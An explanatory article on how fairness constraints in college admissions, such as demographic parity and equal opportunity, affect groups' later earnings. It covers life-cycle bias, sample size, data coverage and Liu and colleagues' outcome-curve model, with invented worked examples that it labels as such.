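# Delayed impact of fairness-constrained decisions: college admissions and later earnings

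## The decision, the fairness rule and the later outcome

The delayed impact of a decision is its effect on the well-being of a person or group that becomes visible only after a lag. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions about loans, jobs, bail or university places treat social groups fairly. Most of that research checks a decision when it is made, for instance by comparing admission rates between groups. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to the groups afterwards. They showed that rules designed to protect a disadvantaged group can leave it better off, unchanged or worse off. Social scientists had been studying the effects of affirmative action since at least the 1980s, mostly using different terms.

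College admissions has an unusually long lag between decision and outcome. A student who applies to a selective college at 18 hears back within months, but whether she earns a degree, there or elsewhere, becomes clear only when she is 22 to 24. She may then spend several years in graduate school, which is one reason earnings in the twenties are a poor guide to later earnings. A reasonably informative figure is available only in her thirties. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) links admissions records from several elite private US colleges to income tax records. The outcomes it reports follow the same timeline: attendance at elite graduate schools, work at prestigious firms and top-1% earnings. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming now has a Substack* (2023), Deming gives the age for the earnings measure as 33. The outcome horizon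 is the time between a decision and the measurement of its result. It is zero for an admission rate, about four to six years for graduation and fifteen years for earnings at 33.

### Scores, thresholds and two fairness rules

An institution choosing among many applicants usually reduces its information about each one to a score. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, a score x might represent how well prepared an applicant is for college, and an applicant with that score succeeds with probability ρ(x). A selection rule assigns a probability of admission to each score in each group. The simplest rule is a threshold, where the college admits everyone who scores above a cut-off and rejects everyone below it. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that the college admits.

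A college with no fairness requirement would choose the rule that best serves its own objective, which might be its ratings or alumni donations. In the model, this unconstrained policy sets one threshold for all groups, so selection rates differ between groups if their scores do. A fairness rule typically changes this by allowing different thresholds for different groups.

Demographic parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal across groups. With D = 1 for admission and A for the applicant's group, which is either a or b, it reads:

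$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed an alternative, equal opportunity. It compares only the people who would succeed, and requires the institution to select them at the same rate in every group. With Y = 1 for success:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

Google's glossary of fairness terms for developers gives a worked example in which Lilliputians and Brobdingnagians, two peoples from *Gulliver's Travels*, apply to a mathematics programme. Lilliputian schools teach plenty of mathematics and Brobdingnagian schools teach none, so 90 of 100 Lilliputian applicants are qualified, compared with only 10 of 100 Brobdingnagians.

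| Applicants | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilliputian, qualified | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Lilliputian, unqualified | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Brobdingnagian, qualified | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Brobdingnagian, unqualified | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The university admits 48% of Lilliputians (45 + 3 out of 100) and 14% of Brobdingnagians (5 + 9 out of 100), so it violates demographic parity. It admits half of the qualified applicants in each group (45 of 90 Lilliputians and 5 of 10 Brobdingnagians), so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

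If the university kept its 62 places and switched to demographic parity, it would have to admit 31 applicants from each group. Only ten Brobdingnagians are qualified, so at least 21 of their 31 places would go to unqualified applicants. To satisfy both rules at once, the university would have to turn away at least seven of the ten qualified Brobdingnagians.

Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. A college can comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as it admits the same percentage of each. And if the groups succeed at different rates, even a college that could predict success perfectly may not admit all the applicants who will succeed and no one else, which equal opportunity always allows. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, counter that equal opportunity ignores the structural differences behind unequal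 qualifications. In the example, it takes the missing mathematics lessons as given. They think demographic parity is better suited to breaking such a pattern, but warn that it can harm the people it is meant to help, as when a bank lends to someone who cannot repay.

### What counts as success

A registrar can compute demographic parity on decision day from the list of admissions. Equal opportunity requires the "qualified" label, which in practice nobody has yet. The college must first choose which outcome will define "qualified" and then wait for it. Liu and colleagues mention graduating, graduating with honours and finding a job as possible meanings of success in college.

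Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, argue that college grades are a doubtful target because poor access to learning resources, the psychological pressure of negative stereotypes and biased grading can all lower disadvantaged students' grades, even when those students could achieve as much as others. First-year grades share this problem, though they are tempting to use because they are available soonest.

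The size of the gap between groups also depends on the measure. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) prints figures from a US survey of students who went on to college, with a follow-up in 2000:

| Measure of success | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree by 2000 | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| College grade average of 2.75 or more | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| College grade average of 3.25 or more | 48.4% | 31.1% |

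Black students were about 85% as likely as white students to count as successes under the looser grade standard, and about 64% as likely under the stricter one. The table covers only 469 Black students, so each of their success rates has a standard error of around two percentage points, but the difference between the two grade standards is much larger than that.

Changing the definition of success can change whether the same admission decisions pass a fairness test. In an invented continuation of the Lilliputian example, success means earning above a fixed sum at 33 instead of being qualified. Sixty Lilliputian applicants would earn more than that sum, and the university admitted 36 of them. Ten Brobdingnagian applicants would, and it admitted 4. The university made the same decisions as before, but it now fails the equal opportunity test it had passed, because it admitted 60% of the future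 high earners among the Lilliputians and 40% among the Brobdingnagians.

A further difficulty is that college admissions data typically include no outcomes for rejected applicants, as *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) points out. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data that record success or failure only for the people an institution selected. At a real university, the figure of 45 qualified Lilliputians in the "rejected" column would be an estimate.

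Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, distinguish two ways of defining success for all applicants, including those rejected. One counts applicants who eventually earned a degree, at the college in question or elsewhere. The other counts applicants who would earn a degree if the college admitted them. The difference matters because admission itself affects who graduates. If nobody could graduate without getting into this one college, every graduate would be someone it had admitted. Under the first definition, the share of successful applicants who were admitted would then be 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity would hold however the college chose. The second definition avoids this problem, but it depends on an outcome that nobody can observe for a rejected applicant. Earnings are even harder to handle, because most rejected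 applicants go on to earn something, after fifteen years of other influences.

### Even-handed, helpful, equalising

Someone who calls an admissions rule fair may mean that it was even-handed, that it helped the students it let in, or that it narrowed the gap between groups. People often treat these claims as the same, but they need different evidence.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity both test whether the decisions themselves are even-handed. To find out whether admission helped, a researcher has to compare how admitted students fared with how they would have fared if they had not been admitted. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) makes such a comparison for whole groups, between each group's graduation rate under the college's rule and its rate if the college did not exist. The gap between groups is a separate measure that depends on everyone's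 outcomes, including those of rejected applicants, and it can widen while both groups gain. In most studies of educational technology, according to Kizilcec and Lee, disadvantaged students benefit but advantaged students benefit more.

*Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) uses a numerical example to show that selecting two groups at equal rates can leave their welfare unequal. Suppose a person's welfare is 1 if selected and 0 if not, minus 1 for anyone in a disadvantaged group. Selecting half of each group satisfies demographic parity, but average welfare is then 0.5 in the advantaged group and −0.5 in the disadvantaged group, the same gap as if nobody were selected. To close the gap, the institution would have to select everyone from the disadvantaged group and no one from the other, which is the largest possible departure from demographic parity. The numbers are artificial,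 but the point applies whenever a group's disadvantage has sources besides the decision in question.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, found something similar over a short horizon using real data. Their Swiss records covered people who registered as unemployed in 2003, among whom 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. They simulated an employment office that predicts each person's risk of long-term unemployment and uses the predictions to decide who gets priority for training programmes. They then repeated the simulation with predictions constrained towards demographic parity or equal opportunity between the sexes. In every variant, the constrained predictions left a larger gender gap than the unconstrained ones. Women's predicted risk was higher on average, so the unconstrained scores gave them more places in effective courses.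 The constraints lowered women's scores towards men's. Men and women then got roughly equal numbers of places and improved by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same.

In the same study, job-search programmes, the most common kind on offer, appeared to raise the average participant's risk of long-term unemployment by two or three percentage points. An office that gave these places to equal shares of men and women would satisfy demographic parity, but it would leave participants slightly worse off and, if the effect were the same for both sexes, would not narrow the gap between them. These results depend on the assumptions that the records capture whatever guided the caseworkers' original choices and that a course works equally well when different people attend it. They also stop at twelve months of unemployment, far short of a fifteen-year earnings horizon.

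Nilforoshan and colleagues studied a stricter version of equal opportunity in college admissions. It equalises admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted and, separately, among those who would not. They proved that for a college that values both graduation and diversity, this constraint almost always leads to a policy that does worse on both than some other policy.

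Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". The Swiss simulation supports the weaker claim that a fairness constraint's effect on outcomes can be worked out, but only with estimates of how selection affects each kind of person. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity includes those estimates.

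### Coded constraints and admissions policies

"Fairness-constrained" can describe software or human policy. For a programmer, it means that a fairness requirement is built into the software. Google lists three ways to do this: adjusting a model's output afterwards, penalising violations of a fairness metric during training, or adding the requirement to the optimisation problem. Human policies, such as race-conscious admissions, can also constrain decisions. Schwöbel and Remmers treat gender quotas for company boards as algorithmic in a broad sense, because the people making the appointments follow a set of rules, even if the rules are only implicit.

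Giving a group a bonus in admissions is equivalent to giving it a lower threshold. Nilforoshan and colleagues write a college's preferences as an applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus λ for members of an underrepresented group. A college that admits everyone whose total exceeds c therefore admits members of that group whose chance of graduating exceeds c − λ. Software can do the same thing openly. One simulation in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* ranks Black and white applicants on separate lists and works down the list of Black applicants until it reaches a target share of the class.

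Auditors can check a fairness rule more exactly in software than in college admissions. They can test whether software equalises two rates, but an admissions office that weighs race among many other considerations may have no explicit threshold and may never have aimed at equal rates.

Most of the long-run earnings evidence comes from human admissions policies because coded policies are too recent. Hardt and colleagues published their definition of equal opportunity in 2016, and a student who applied to college that year at 18 is 28 in 2026. The earnings studies can measure the effect of raising or lowering a group's chances of admission. Their results are relevant to demographic parity and equal opportunity only to the extent that imposing either rule would change those chances in a similar way and for similar applicants.

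## When earnings become an informative measure

An admissions policy takes time to show up in earnings partly because the students must first grow older. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in June 2023, and the first class chosen under the new rules entered college in autumn 2024. The 18-year-olds in that class will turn 33 in 2039.

For the same reason, studies that have earnings at 33 describe the admissions of an earlier period. Chetty and colleagues used the classes entering in 2010–15 to show who attends elite colleges. When the first version of their paper came out in 2023, the oldest of those students were about 31, so they had to use earlier classes for the long-run results.

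### Why early earnings mislead

Economists use the term life-cycle bias for the error made when earnings at one age stand in for lifetime earnings. Haider and Solon (2006), in *Life-Cycle Variation in the Association between Current and Lifetime Earnings*, describe it with one equation:

$$y_{it} = \lambda_t\, y_i + v_{it}$$

Here y_it is the logarithm of person i's earnings at age t, y_i is the logarithm of that person's lifetime earnings, and v_it is an error. The factor λ_t depends on age, but researchers had usually assumed that it was 1 throughout a career, which would make earnings at any one age noisy but right on average. If admission raises log lifetime earnings by β, a comparison of admitted and rejected applicants at age t will show λ_t × β, which is half the effect at an age when λ_t is 0.5.

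The factor starts low because people with high lifetime earnings tend to be those whose pay grows fastest, so early in their careers they don't yet earn much more than others. In *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?*, Deming finds that US college graduates' earnings advantage over non-graduates grows from 27% at age 25 to 60% at 55, mainly because graduates move into professional jobs where pay rises with experience.

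Haider and Solon estimated the factor from the social security records of 821 American men born in 1931–33. It was 0.24 at age 19, reached about 1 at 32 and stayed fairly close to 1 until the mid-forties. The records capped earnings at the maximum taxable amount, which 62% of the men had reached in 1965, so Haider and Solon filled in the missing top earnings by assuming a bell-shaped distribution of log earnings. Böhlmark and Lindquist (2006), in *Life-Cycle Variations in the Association between Current and Lifetime Income*, used Swedish tax data without this cap and found a very similar pattern for men, though the factor differed between men and women and between generations.

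In Canada the factor rises more slowly. Chen, Ostrovsky and Piraino (2016), in *Intergenerational Income Transmission*, put it at 0.47 at age 25, 0.66 at 30, 0.74 at 33 and 0.82 at 35 for men, reaching 1 only at 43. They lacked data on full careers, so they used average earnings between ages 35 and 55 as "lifetime" earnings. This pushes the age of best fit towards the middle of that range and probably explains some of the difference. The estimate at 25 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.60.

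Bhuller, Mogstad and Salvanes (2011), in *Life-cycle bias and the returns to schooling in current and lifetime earnings*, come closest to the admissions question because they studied the return to education directly. Using Norwegian men's earnings over nearly their entire careers, they found that earnings before age 30 understate the lifetime return to schooling and earnings after 40 overstate it. The bias was smallest at age 32 or 33. Controlling for age does not remove this bias, because earnings grow at different rates for more and less educated people.

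Earnings at 33, the age Chetty and colleagues use, are therefore a reasonable but imperfect measure. They reflect roughly the whole lifetime gap in the American estimates and about three-quarters of it in the Canadian ones.

### When the gap changes sign

Graduate study can erase or even reverse an early earnings gap. Suppose a selective college admits 100 students and rejects 100 similar applicants, who go elsewhere. Forty of the admitted students are in graduate school at age 25, compared with 10 of the rejected applicants. Graduate students each earn $15,000 from part-time work.

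| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| In graduate school at 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Earnings at 25 of those in full-time work | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| **Average earnings at 25, everyone** | **$39,000** | **$46,500** |
| Earnings at 35 with a graduate degree | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Earnings at 35 without one | $85,000 | $80,000 |
| **Average earnings at 35, everyone** | **$99,000** | **$84,000** |

Admission appears to lower earnings by $7,500 a year at age 25 and raise them by $15,000 at 35. Leaving out the graduate students makes the estimate at 25 positive, but at $5,000 it is still far too small, because it ignores the people who will gain most. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Chetty and colleagues estimate that attending one of the 12 colleges they call Ivy-Plus, instead of a typical leading public university, nearly doubles a borderline applicant's chance of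 going to an elite graduate school.

A positive λ_t cannot turn a lifetime gain into a loss at 25. The reversal happens because the error v_it is related to admission. Using the equation to correct an estimate assumes that the two are unrelated, so a researcher cannot get the lifetime effect by dividing the gap at 25 by 0.47. Bhuller and colleagues tested this kind of correction and found that the equation was good at predicting the best age to measure earnings but much less useful for correcting estimates made at other ages.

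Real data show a similar reversal by family background. Mello, Nybom and Stuhler (2025), in *A Lifecycle Estimator of Intergenerational Income Mobility*, compared Swedish men with college degrees. Those whose fathers were in the top quarter of earners made less in their mid-twenties than those with fathers in the bottom quarter, but around 40% more by age 40. Someone who measured their earnings only at 25 might conclude that college had eliminated the advantage of having a high-earning father.

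Mello and colleagues also warn that the best age for measuring earnings varies by country and period, and that researchers seldom know it. In *Heterogeneous Income Profiles and Life-Cycle Bias in Intergenerational Mobility Estimation*, Nybom and Stuhler (2011) found that even at the most suitable ages, estimates of the link between parents' and children's incomes were still biased by about 20%.

Before-and-after studies can also mislead if they measure the two sets of students at different ages. Suppose the lifetime earnings gap between two groups stays at 0.20 log points, or roughly 20%. Using the Canadian factors, the measured gap would be 0.16 among students measured at 35 and 0.13 among later students measured at 30. A policy introduced between the two classes would seem to have narrowed the gap even if it had no effect. Bhuller and colleagues found this problem in Norway, where a large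 apparent rise in the return to schooling since the 1980s disappeared when they looked only at people aged 32–33.

### Small effects, spread thinly

Even at the right age, the effect of an admissions policy may be too small to find. Earnings vary enormously between people with similar backgrounds and grades. Assume that this leftover variation has a standard deviation σ of 0.7 log points, and that a researcher wants to detect an effect δ of 0.05, or about 5%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that the study would find a real effect of that size four times out of five and would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. A simple comparison of two equal groups then needs this many people in each:

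$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.49}{0.0025} \approx 3{,}100$$

Most studies of admissions bans use difference-in-differences, which compares one group's change after a policy with another group's change over the same period. The estimate combines four averages (two groups, before and after), each with its own sampling error, so the required sample doubles to about 6,150 people per average, or nearly 25,000 in all.

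A larger comparison group helps a little. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) analysed California data in which applicants from other groups outnumbered underrepresented minority (URM) applicants (Black, Hispanic and Native American) by more than four to one. At exactly four to one, the required sample is about 3,850 people in each minority cell and 15,400 in each comparison cell.

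These figures assume that the policy changes everyone's earnings by 5%, but many applicants would attend the same college under either rule. Bleemer found that California's ban on affirmative action made URM applicants 7.6 percentage points less likely to enrol at the three most selective University of California campuses, although others moved between less selective colleges.

Suppose a tenth of applicants change college and each of them loses 5% of earnings. The average loss across all applicants is only 0.5%. Because the effect is squared in the formula, one that is ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many people:

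| Average effect on all applicants | Simple comparison, per group | Difference-in-differences, per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (everyone affected) | 3,100 | 6,150 |
| 0.5% (a tenth affected) | 308,000 | 615,000 |

A study with 6,150 people per cell could reliably detect the policy's effect only if earnings fell by about 39% or rose by about 65% among those who changed college. Measuring earnings too early increases the sample needed. At a factor of 0.47, a 5% lifetime effect appears as an effect of about 2.4%, and detecting it takes about four and a half times as many people.

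Following the same people for several years helps only modestly, because someone who earns a lot one year usually earns a lot the next. For men in their forties and early fifties, Haider and Solon estimate a correlation of 0.89 between log earnings one year apart and 0.75 between log earnings four years apart. With correlations that high, averaging five years of earnings reduces the variance by only about 13%.

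Studying applicants whose admission was uncertain can help much more. Chetty and colleagues compared waitlisted applicants who were admitted with those who were not. They found a small, statistically insignificant effect on average earnings rank, but estimated that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading public one raises the chance of top-1% earnings by about 60%. If, for illustration, that chance rose from 10% to 16%, about 490 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. The choice of earnings measure can therefore matter as much as the sample size.

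In a small sample, a finding of "no significant effect" may not rule out a substantial one. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, the margin of error around the estimated gap is about six percentage points in either direction, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a 5% gain or a 5% loss.

### Whose earnings are in the records

Measuring earnings at the right age in a large sample is of little use if the records leave out the people the policy affected. State wage files are a common source in the US because employers report wages to the state for unemployment insurance. Bleemer's California file leaves out federal employees, the self-employed and people who work in other states, and it has wages for about 69% of applicants. An applicant with no recorded wages might have no job or might have a well-paid one in another state.

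This problem is worse when a policy changes which kinds of people go missing. A change in admissions can do that by sending students to college in another state, where some of them stay. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 20 go on to earn $120,000 and 80 earn $60,000, for an average of $72,000. If a new policy leads ten of the high earners to settle in another state, the average in the state file drops to about $66,700. The policy appears to have cut earnings by about 7%, although everyone earns what they would have earned without it.

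Federal tax records avoid this problem for moves within the US and include reported self-employment income. The College Scorecard, a website run by the US Department of Education, also uses tax data, but only for students who received federal grants or loans. Its main earnings figure for each college is the median ten years after entry, when someone who started at 18 is 28. This median covers only former students who are working and not enrolled, so it leaves out people like the graduate students in the table above.

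The UK's Longitudinal Education Outcomes data link education records to tax and benefit records. The government publishes graduates' earnings one, three, five and ten years after they finish, or up to age 31 for someone who graduates at 21. The data don't include what graduates earn after they move abroad.

| Source | Whose earnings | Main gaps | Typical age |
|---|---|---|---|
| California wage file (Bleemer) | Applicants in covered jobs in the state | Other states, federal jobs, self-employment | 24–34 |
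| US tax records (Chetty and colleagues) | Applicants to the colleges studied | Unreported income | 33 |
| College Scorecard | Students with federal aid | Unaided students, those still studying | 28 |
| UK Longitudinal Education Outcomes | Graduates | People who move abroad | 22–31 |
| Norwegian registers (Bhuller and colleagues) | All residents | People who move abroad | 20–58 |

The Scorecard and the published UK figures also group people by the college or course they attended, so they cannot show what happened to the applicants a college rejected. To study admissions, a researcher needs the college's own application records, linked to each applicant's earnings.

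Earnings data need to include the highest earnings as well as cover the right people. The cap in Haider and Solon's social security records would hide most of an effect on reaching the top 1%. Bleemer's wage data have a milder limit, because he replaced the most extreme 1% of values at each end with less extreme ones. That makes averages more stable but makes measured changes at the very top smaller.

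### US federal data since 2025

Long-running surveys fill some of the gaps in tax and wage records because they can record where people applied, what they studied and why they left. The degree and grade figures in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* come from a US federal survey of this kind. In February 2025 the Department of Education cancelled many research contracts, including some for studies that follow students over time. In March it dismissed almost all the staff of its National Center for Education Statistics. Such cuts are hard to reverse because students who were not interviewed at 20 cannot be interviewed at that age later.

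Early earnings have become more important in federal policy. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, an undergraduate programme can lose access to federal student loans if its former students earn too little. The test, which took effect in July 2026, uses the median earnings of federally aided students four years after they complete the programme. It generally compares that median with the median for working adults aged 25 to 34 in the same state who have only a high-school diploma. A programme fails if it falls short in two years out of three.

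Someone who finishes a bachelor's degree at 22 is 26 at the time of the test, when the Canadian age factor is only 0.48. Many of the workers they are compared with have been earning since they were 18. The test may still identify programmes with very poor results, but it is a weak guide to lifetime earnings and does not show whether an admissions rule helped or harmed applicants.

### The cost of waiting longer

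Waiting until applicants are 40 or 45 avoids misleading early earnings, but every extra year brings new influences on earnings, whose effects a study can mistake for those of the admissions policy. Students who applied to college at 18 in 1996 were 30 when the financial crisis struck in 2008, while those who applied at 18 in 1999 were 27. The earlier group had usually found first jobs before the 2001 recession, while the later group graduated after it.

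Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a recession only if the recession changes both groups' earnings by the same proportion. Suppose it lowers the later minority students' earnings by 4% and those of the comparison group by 2%, and does not affect earlier students' earnings. The estimated effect of the admissions policy will then include the extra 2% loss, an error 40% as large as the 5% effect in the power calculation. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

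Other policies can cause the same confusion. California's ban also ended racial preferences in state hiring and in admission to public graduate schools. Bleemer points out that students who entered college just before or just after the ban all reached the labour market under the new rules, so the change in hiring is less of a concern. But admissions rules kept changing. Some University of California campuses began reducing preferences in 1996, two years before the ban took full effect, and in 2001 the university introduced a new admissions route for top students from each high school.

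Bleemer's main comparison therefore uses only people who applied in 1996–99, a period with no other known changes to the university's admissions rules. Using nearby application years limits initial differences, and following everyone to the same ages limits life-cycle bias. Neither step protects against a later shock that affects the groups differently. Estimating the effect separately at each age can help reveal such a shock, because a gap that opens suddenly in a recession year looks different from one that grows steadily over people's careers.

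How long to wait before measuring earnings depends on which age factors apply. By Haider and Solon's estimates, there is little to gain from waiting past the early thirties. By the Canadian estimates, 47% of a lifetime gap is visible at age 25, 74% at 33 and all of it at 43, but waiting from 33 to 43 adds ten years in which recessions, moves and changes in the law can also affect earnings.

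## A one-step model of later effects

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model that lets researchers learn something about a fairness rule's later effects without waiting fifteen years for earnings data. The model covers a single round of decisions and derives the effects from assumptions about who would succeed if selected and how success or failure affects a person afterwards. It can show why the same rule helps a group in one setting and harms it in another, but not what a real policy did.

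### The parts of the model

Applicants belong either to group A, which is disadvantaged, or to group B. The groups make up shares g_A and g_B of all applicants. As before, x is an applicant's score and ρ(x) is the chance that an applicant with that score succeeds if selected. ρ(x) is the same for both groups. The share of group j with score x is π_j(x), and the institution selects each of these applicants with probability τ_j(x).

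The institution gains u₊ from a success and u₋, a negative number, from a failure. Its expected gain from selecting someone with score x, and its total utility per applicant, are:

$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{U}(\tau) = \sum_{j} g_j \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,u(x)$$

Selection also changes the person's own later position, by c₊ after a success and by c₋ (again negative) after a failure. The expected change for a selected person, and the average change for the whole group, are:

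$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)) \qquad\qquad \Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

The group's average change is therefore a weighted sum of the changes at each score, where the weight is the share of the whole group that has that score and is selected. Rejected people are included in the average with a change of zero. Liu and colleagues mostly discuss bank loans, where the change is in a credit score, but they note that many of their results hold for any measure of well-being.

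In the paper's college example, a successful student might bring the college donations or a better rating, while an unsuccessful one might lower its rating or waste scholarship money. Δ(x) represents the effect of college on the student's later success. The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the ones below are invented. Success raises a student's later annual earnings by $10,000, and failure reduces them by $5,000, perhaps through debt and lost work experience. The college gains 1 unit from a success and loses 1 from a failure.

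| Score | Chance of success | College's expected gain | Student's expected change in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.6 | $8,000 − $1,000 = +$7,000 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 | $4,500 − $2,750 = +$1,750 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.8 | $1,000 − $4,500 = −$3,500 |

Admitting a high scorer benefits both the applicant and the college, and admitting a low scorer harms both. Their interests conflict only over middle scorers, who would gain from a place even though the college would lose slightly by admitting them. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) starts from the same one-round model and calls these applicants "investment candidates".

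### The outcome curve

If u(x) and Δ(x) both rise with the score, then for any given selection rate a threshold rule is best for the institution and for the group. Liu and colleagues can therefore describe each policy by its selection rate, β. The outcome curve plots the group's average change against that rate. Its slope is the expected change for the last person admitted, whose score is Q(β):

$$\frac{d\,\Delta\mu_j}{d\beta} = \Delta\big(Q_j(\beta)\big)$$

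As the college admits more of the group, it reaches people with lower scores, so the curve's slope falls. The curve typically rises to a peak and then declines.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented college, 100 of them from group A. Of those 100, 10 are high scorers, 20 are middle scorers and 70 are low scorers. The high scorers are admitted first and gain $7,000 each, a total of $70,000, or $700 per member of the group. The middle scorers are admitted next and gain $1,750 each, which adds $350 per member. Each low scorer admitted after that loses $3,500.

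| Share of group A admitted | Average change per member of A | |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | |
| 10% | +$700 | Unconstrained policy |
| 30% | +$1,050 | Peak |
| 40% | +$700 | Same as the unconstrained policy |
| 60% | $0 | Harm threshold |
| 80% | −$700 | |
| 100% | −$1,400 | |

A policy causes active harm if it lowers the group's average earnings, which here happens when more than 60% of group A is admitted. It causes relative harm if the group does worse than under the unconstrained policy. Admitting half of group A would raise its average earnings by $350, but this is relative harm because the gain is $350 smaller than under the unconstrained policy. The group does better than under the unconstrained policy only at admission rates between 10% and 40%. Rates below 10% also cause relative harm, because they leave out high scorers.

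### How group B changes the result

A fairness rule ties group A's selection rate to group B's, so its effect on A depends partly on B's scores. In one version of the example, group B's 900 applicants are 30% high scorers, 40% middle and 30% low. In another, they are 80% high, 10% middle and 10% low. Without a fairness rule, the college admits only high scorers, so it takes 30% of group B in the first version and 80% in the second. In both versions, it takes 10% of group A, and group A gains $700 per member.

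Under demographic parity, the college looks for the most profitable common rate. Raising that rate by one percentage point adds one student from A and nine from B. In the first version of group B:

- Between 10% and 30%, each step adds a middle scorer from A (−0.1) and nine high scorers from B (+5.4). The college gains 5.3 units, so it continues.
- Beyond 30%, each step adds a low scorer from A (−0.8) and nine middle scorers from B (−0.9). The college would lose 1.7 units, so it stops.

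Both groups end up with a 30% admission rate, and group A gains $1,050 per member. In the second version, group B still has high scorers left to admit at 30%. With each further step, the college loses 0.8 units on a low scorer from A but gains 5.4 from B, so it raises the admission rate to 80%, by which point it has admitted 50 of group A's low scorers. Group A's total change is $70,000 + $35,000 − $175,000, a loss of $700 per member.

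Equal opportunity requires the college to admit the same share of future successes from each group. Group A would have an expected 24 successes if everyone were admitted: 8 among its high scorers, 9 among its middle scorers and 7 among its low scorers. In the first version, group B has 405 potential successes, of which 216, or 53.3%, are among the high scorers. The same share of group A's 24 is 12.8. The college gets 8 of these by admitting A's high scorers and the other 4.8 by admitting about 10.7 middle scorers. It admits 20.7% of group A, whose members gain an average of about $890.

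In the second version, 576 of group B's 625.5 potential successes are high scorers, which is 92.1%. To match that share in group A, the college needs 22.1 successes, but the high and middle scorers supply only 17. To get the other 5.1, it admits 51 low scorers, about 46 of whom will fail. Turning away high scorers from group B instead would be worse for the college. It admits 81% of group A in total, and the group loses about $740 per member.

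| Policy | B splits 30/40/30: admission rates (A, B) | Change for A | B splits 80/10/10: admission rates (A, B) | Change for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10%, 30% | +$700 | 10%, 80% | +$700 |
| Demographic parity | 30%, 30% | +$1,050 | 80%, 80% | −$700 |
| Equal opportunity | 20.7%, 30% | +$890 | 81%, 80% | −$740 |

Under demographic parity, the gap in admission rates is zero in both versions. An auditor who checked only the rates would reach the same conclusion whether the college's policy had raised or lowered group A's earnings.

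Even in the favourable version, the earnings gap grows by $1,050 under demographic parity, because Group B gains $2,100 per member from its 270 high scorers. Under the unconstrained policy, the gap grows by $1,400.

### The main results and their conditions

Liu and colleagues proved that the unconstrained policy never causes active harm if the institution gains only from selecting people who can themselves expect to gain. The invented college meets this condition because it breaks even at a 50% chance of success, whereas a student breaks even at 33%. Liu and colleagues consider the condition plausible for banks because a bank loses the whole loan after a default but earns only interest when the borrower repays.

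A college that depends on tuition fees might not meet this condition. If the invented college lost only 0.1 units from a failure, it would expect to gain 0.01 units even from a low scorer. It would then admit everyone, and group A would lose $1,400 per member. Jabbari and Wang use the term "extractive candidates" for applicants from whom an institution profits at the applicants' expense.

Either fairness rule can improve on the unconstrained policy or cause harm. What matters is where the new selection rate falls on the outcome curve, and this depends on group sizes as well as scores. Demographic parity overshoots when group B's unconstrained rate is above group A's harm threshold and group A is a small enough share of the applicants. In the second version of the example, the college keeps raising the common rate past 30% as long as:

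$$0.6\,(1-g_A) - 0.8\,g_A > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g_A < 0.43$$

If group A made up half of the applicants, the college would admit 30% of each group, and group A would gain $1,050 per member. However, the college would meet the rule by cutting group B's admission rate from 80% to 30%, turning away hundreds of students who would have gained $7,000 each.

Neither rule is always safer than the other. Liu and colleagues found cases in which equal opportunity helps a group that demographic parity harms, and cases in which the reverse happens. They describe one set of conditions that produces the first result. The two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with A's shifted downwards, and the chance of success rises in a straight line with the score. Group A's harm threshold must also be higher than the share of the group that scores above its own average, and A's share of the population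 must lie within a certain range.

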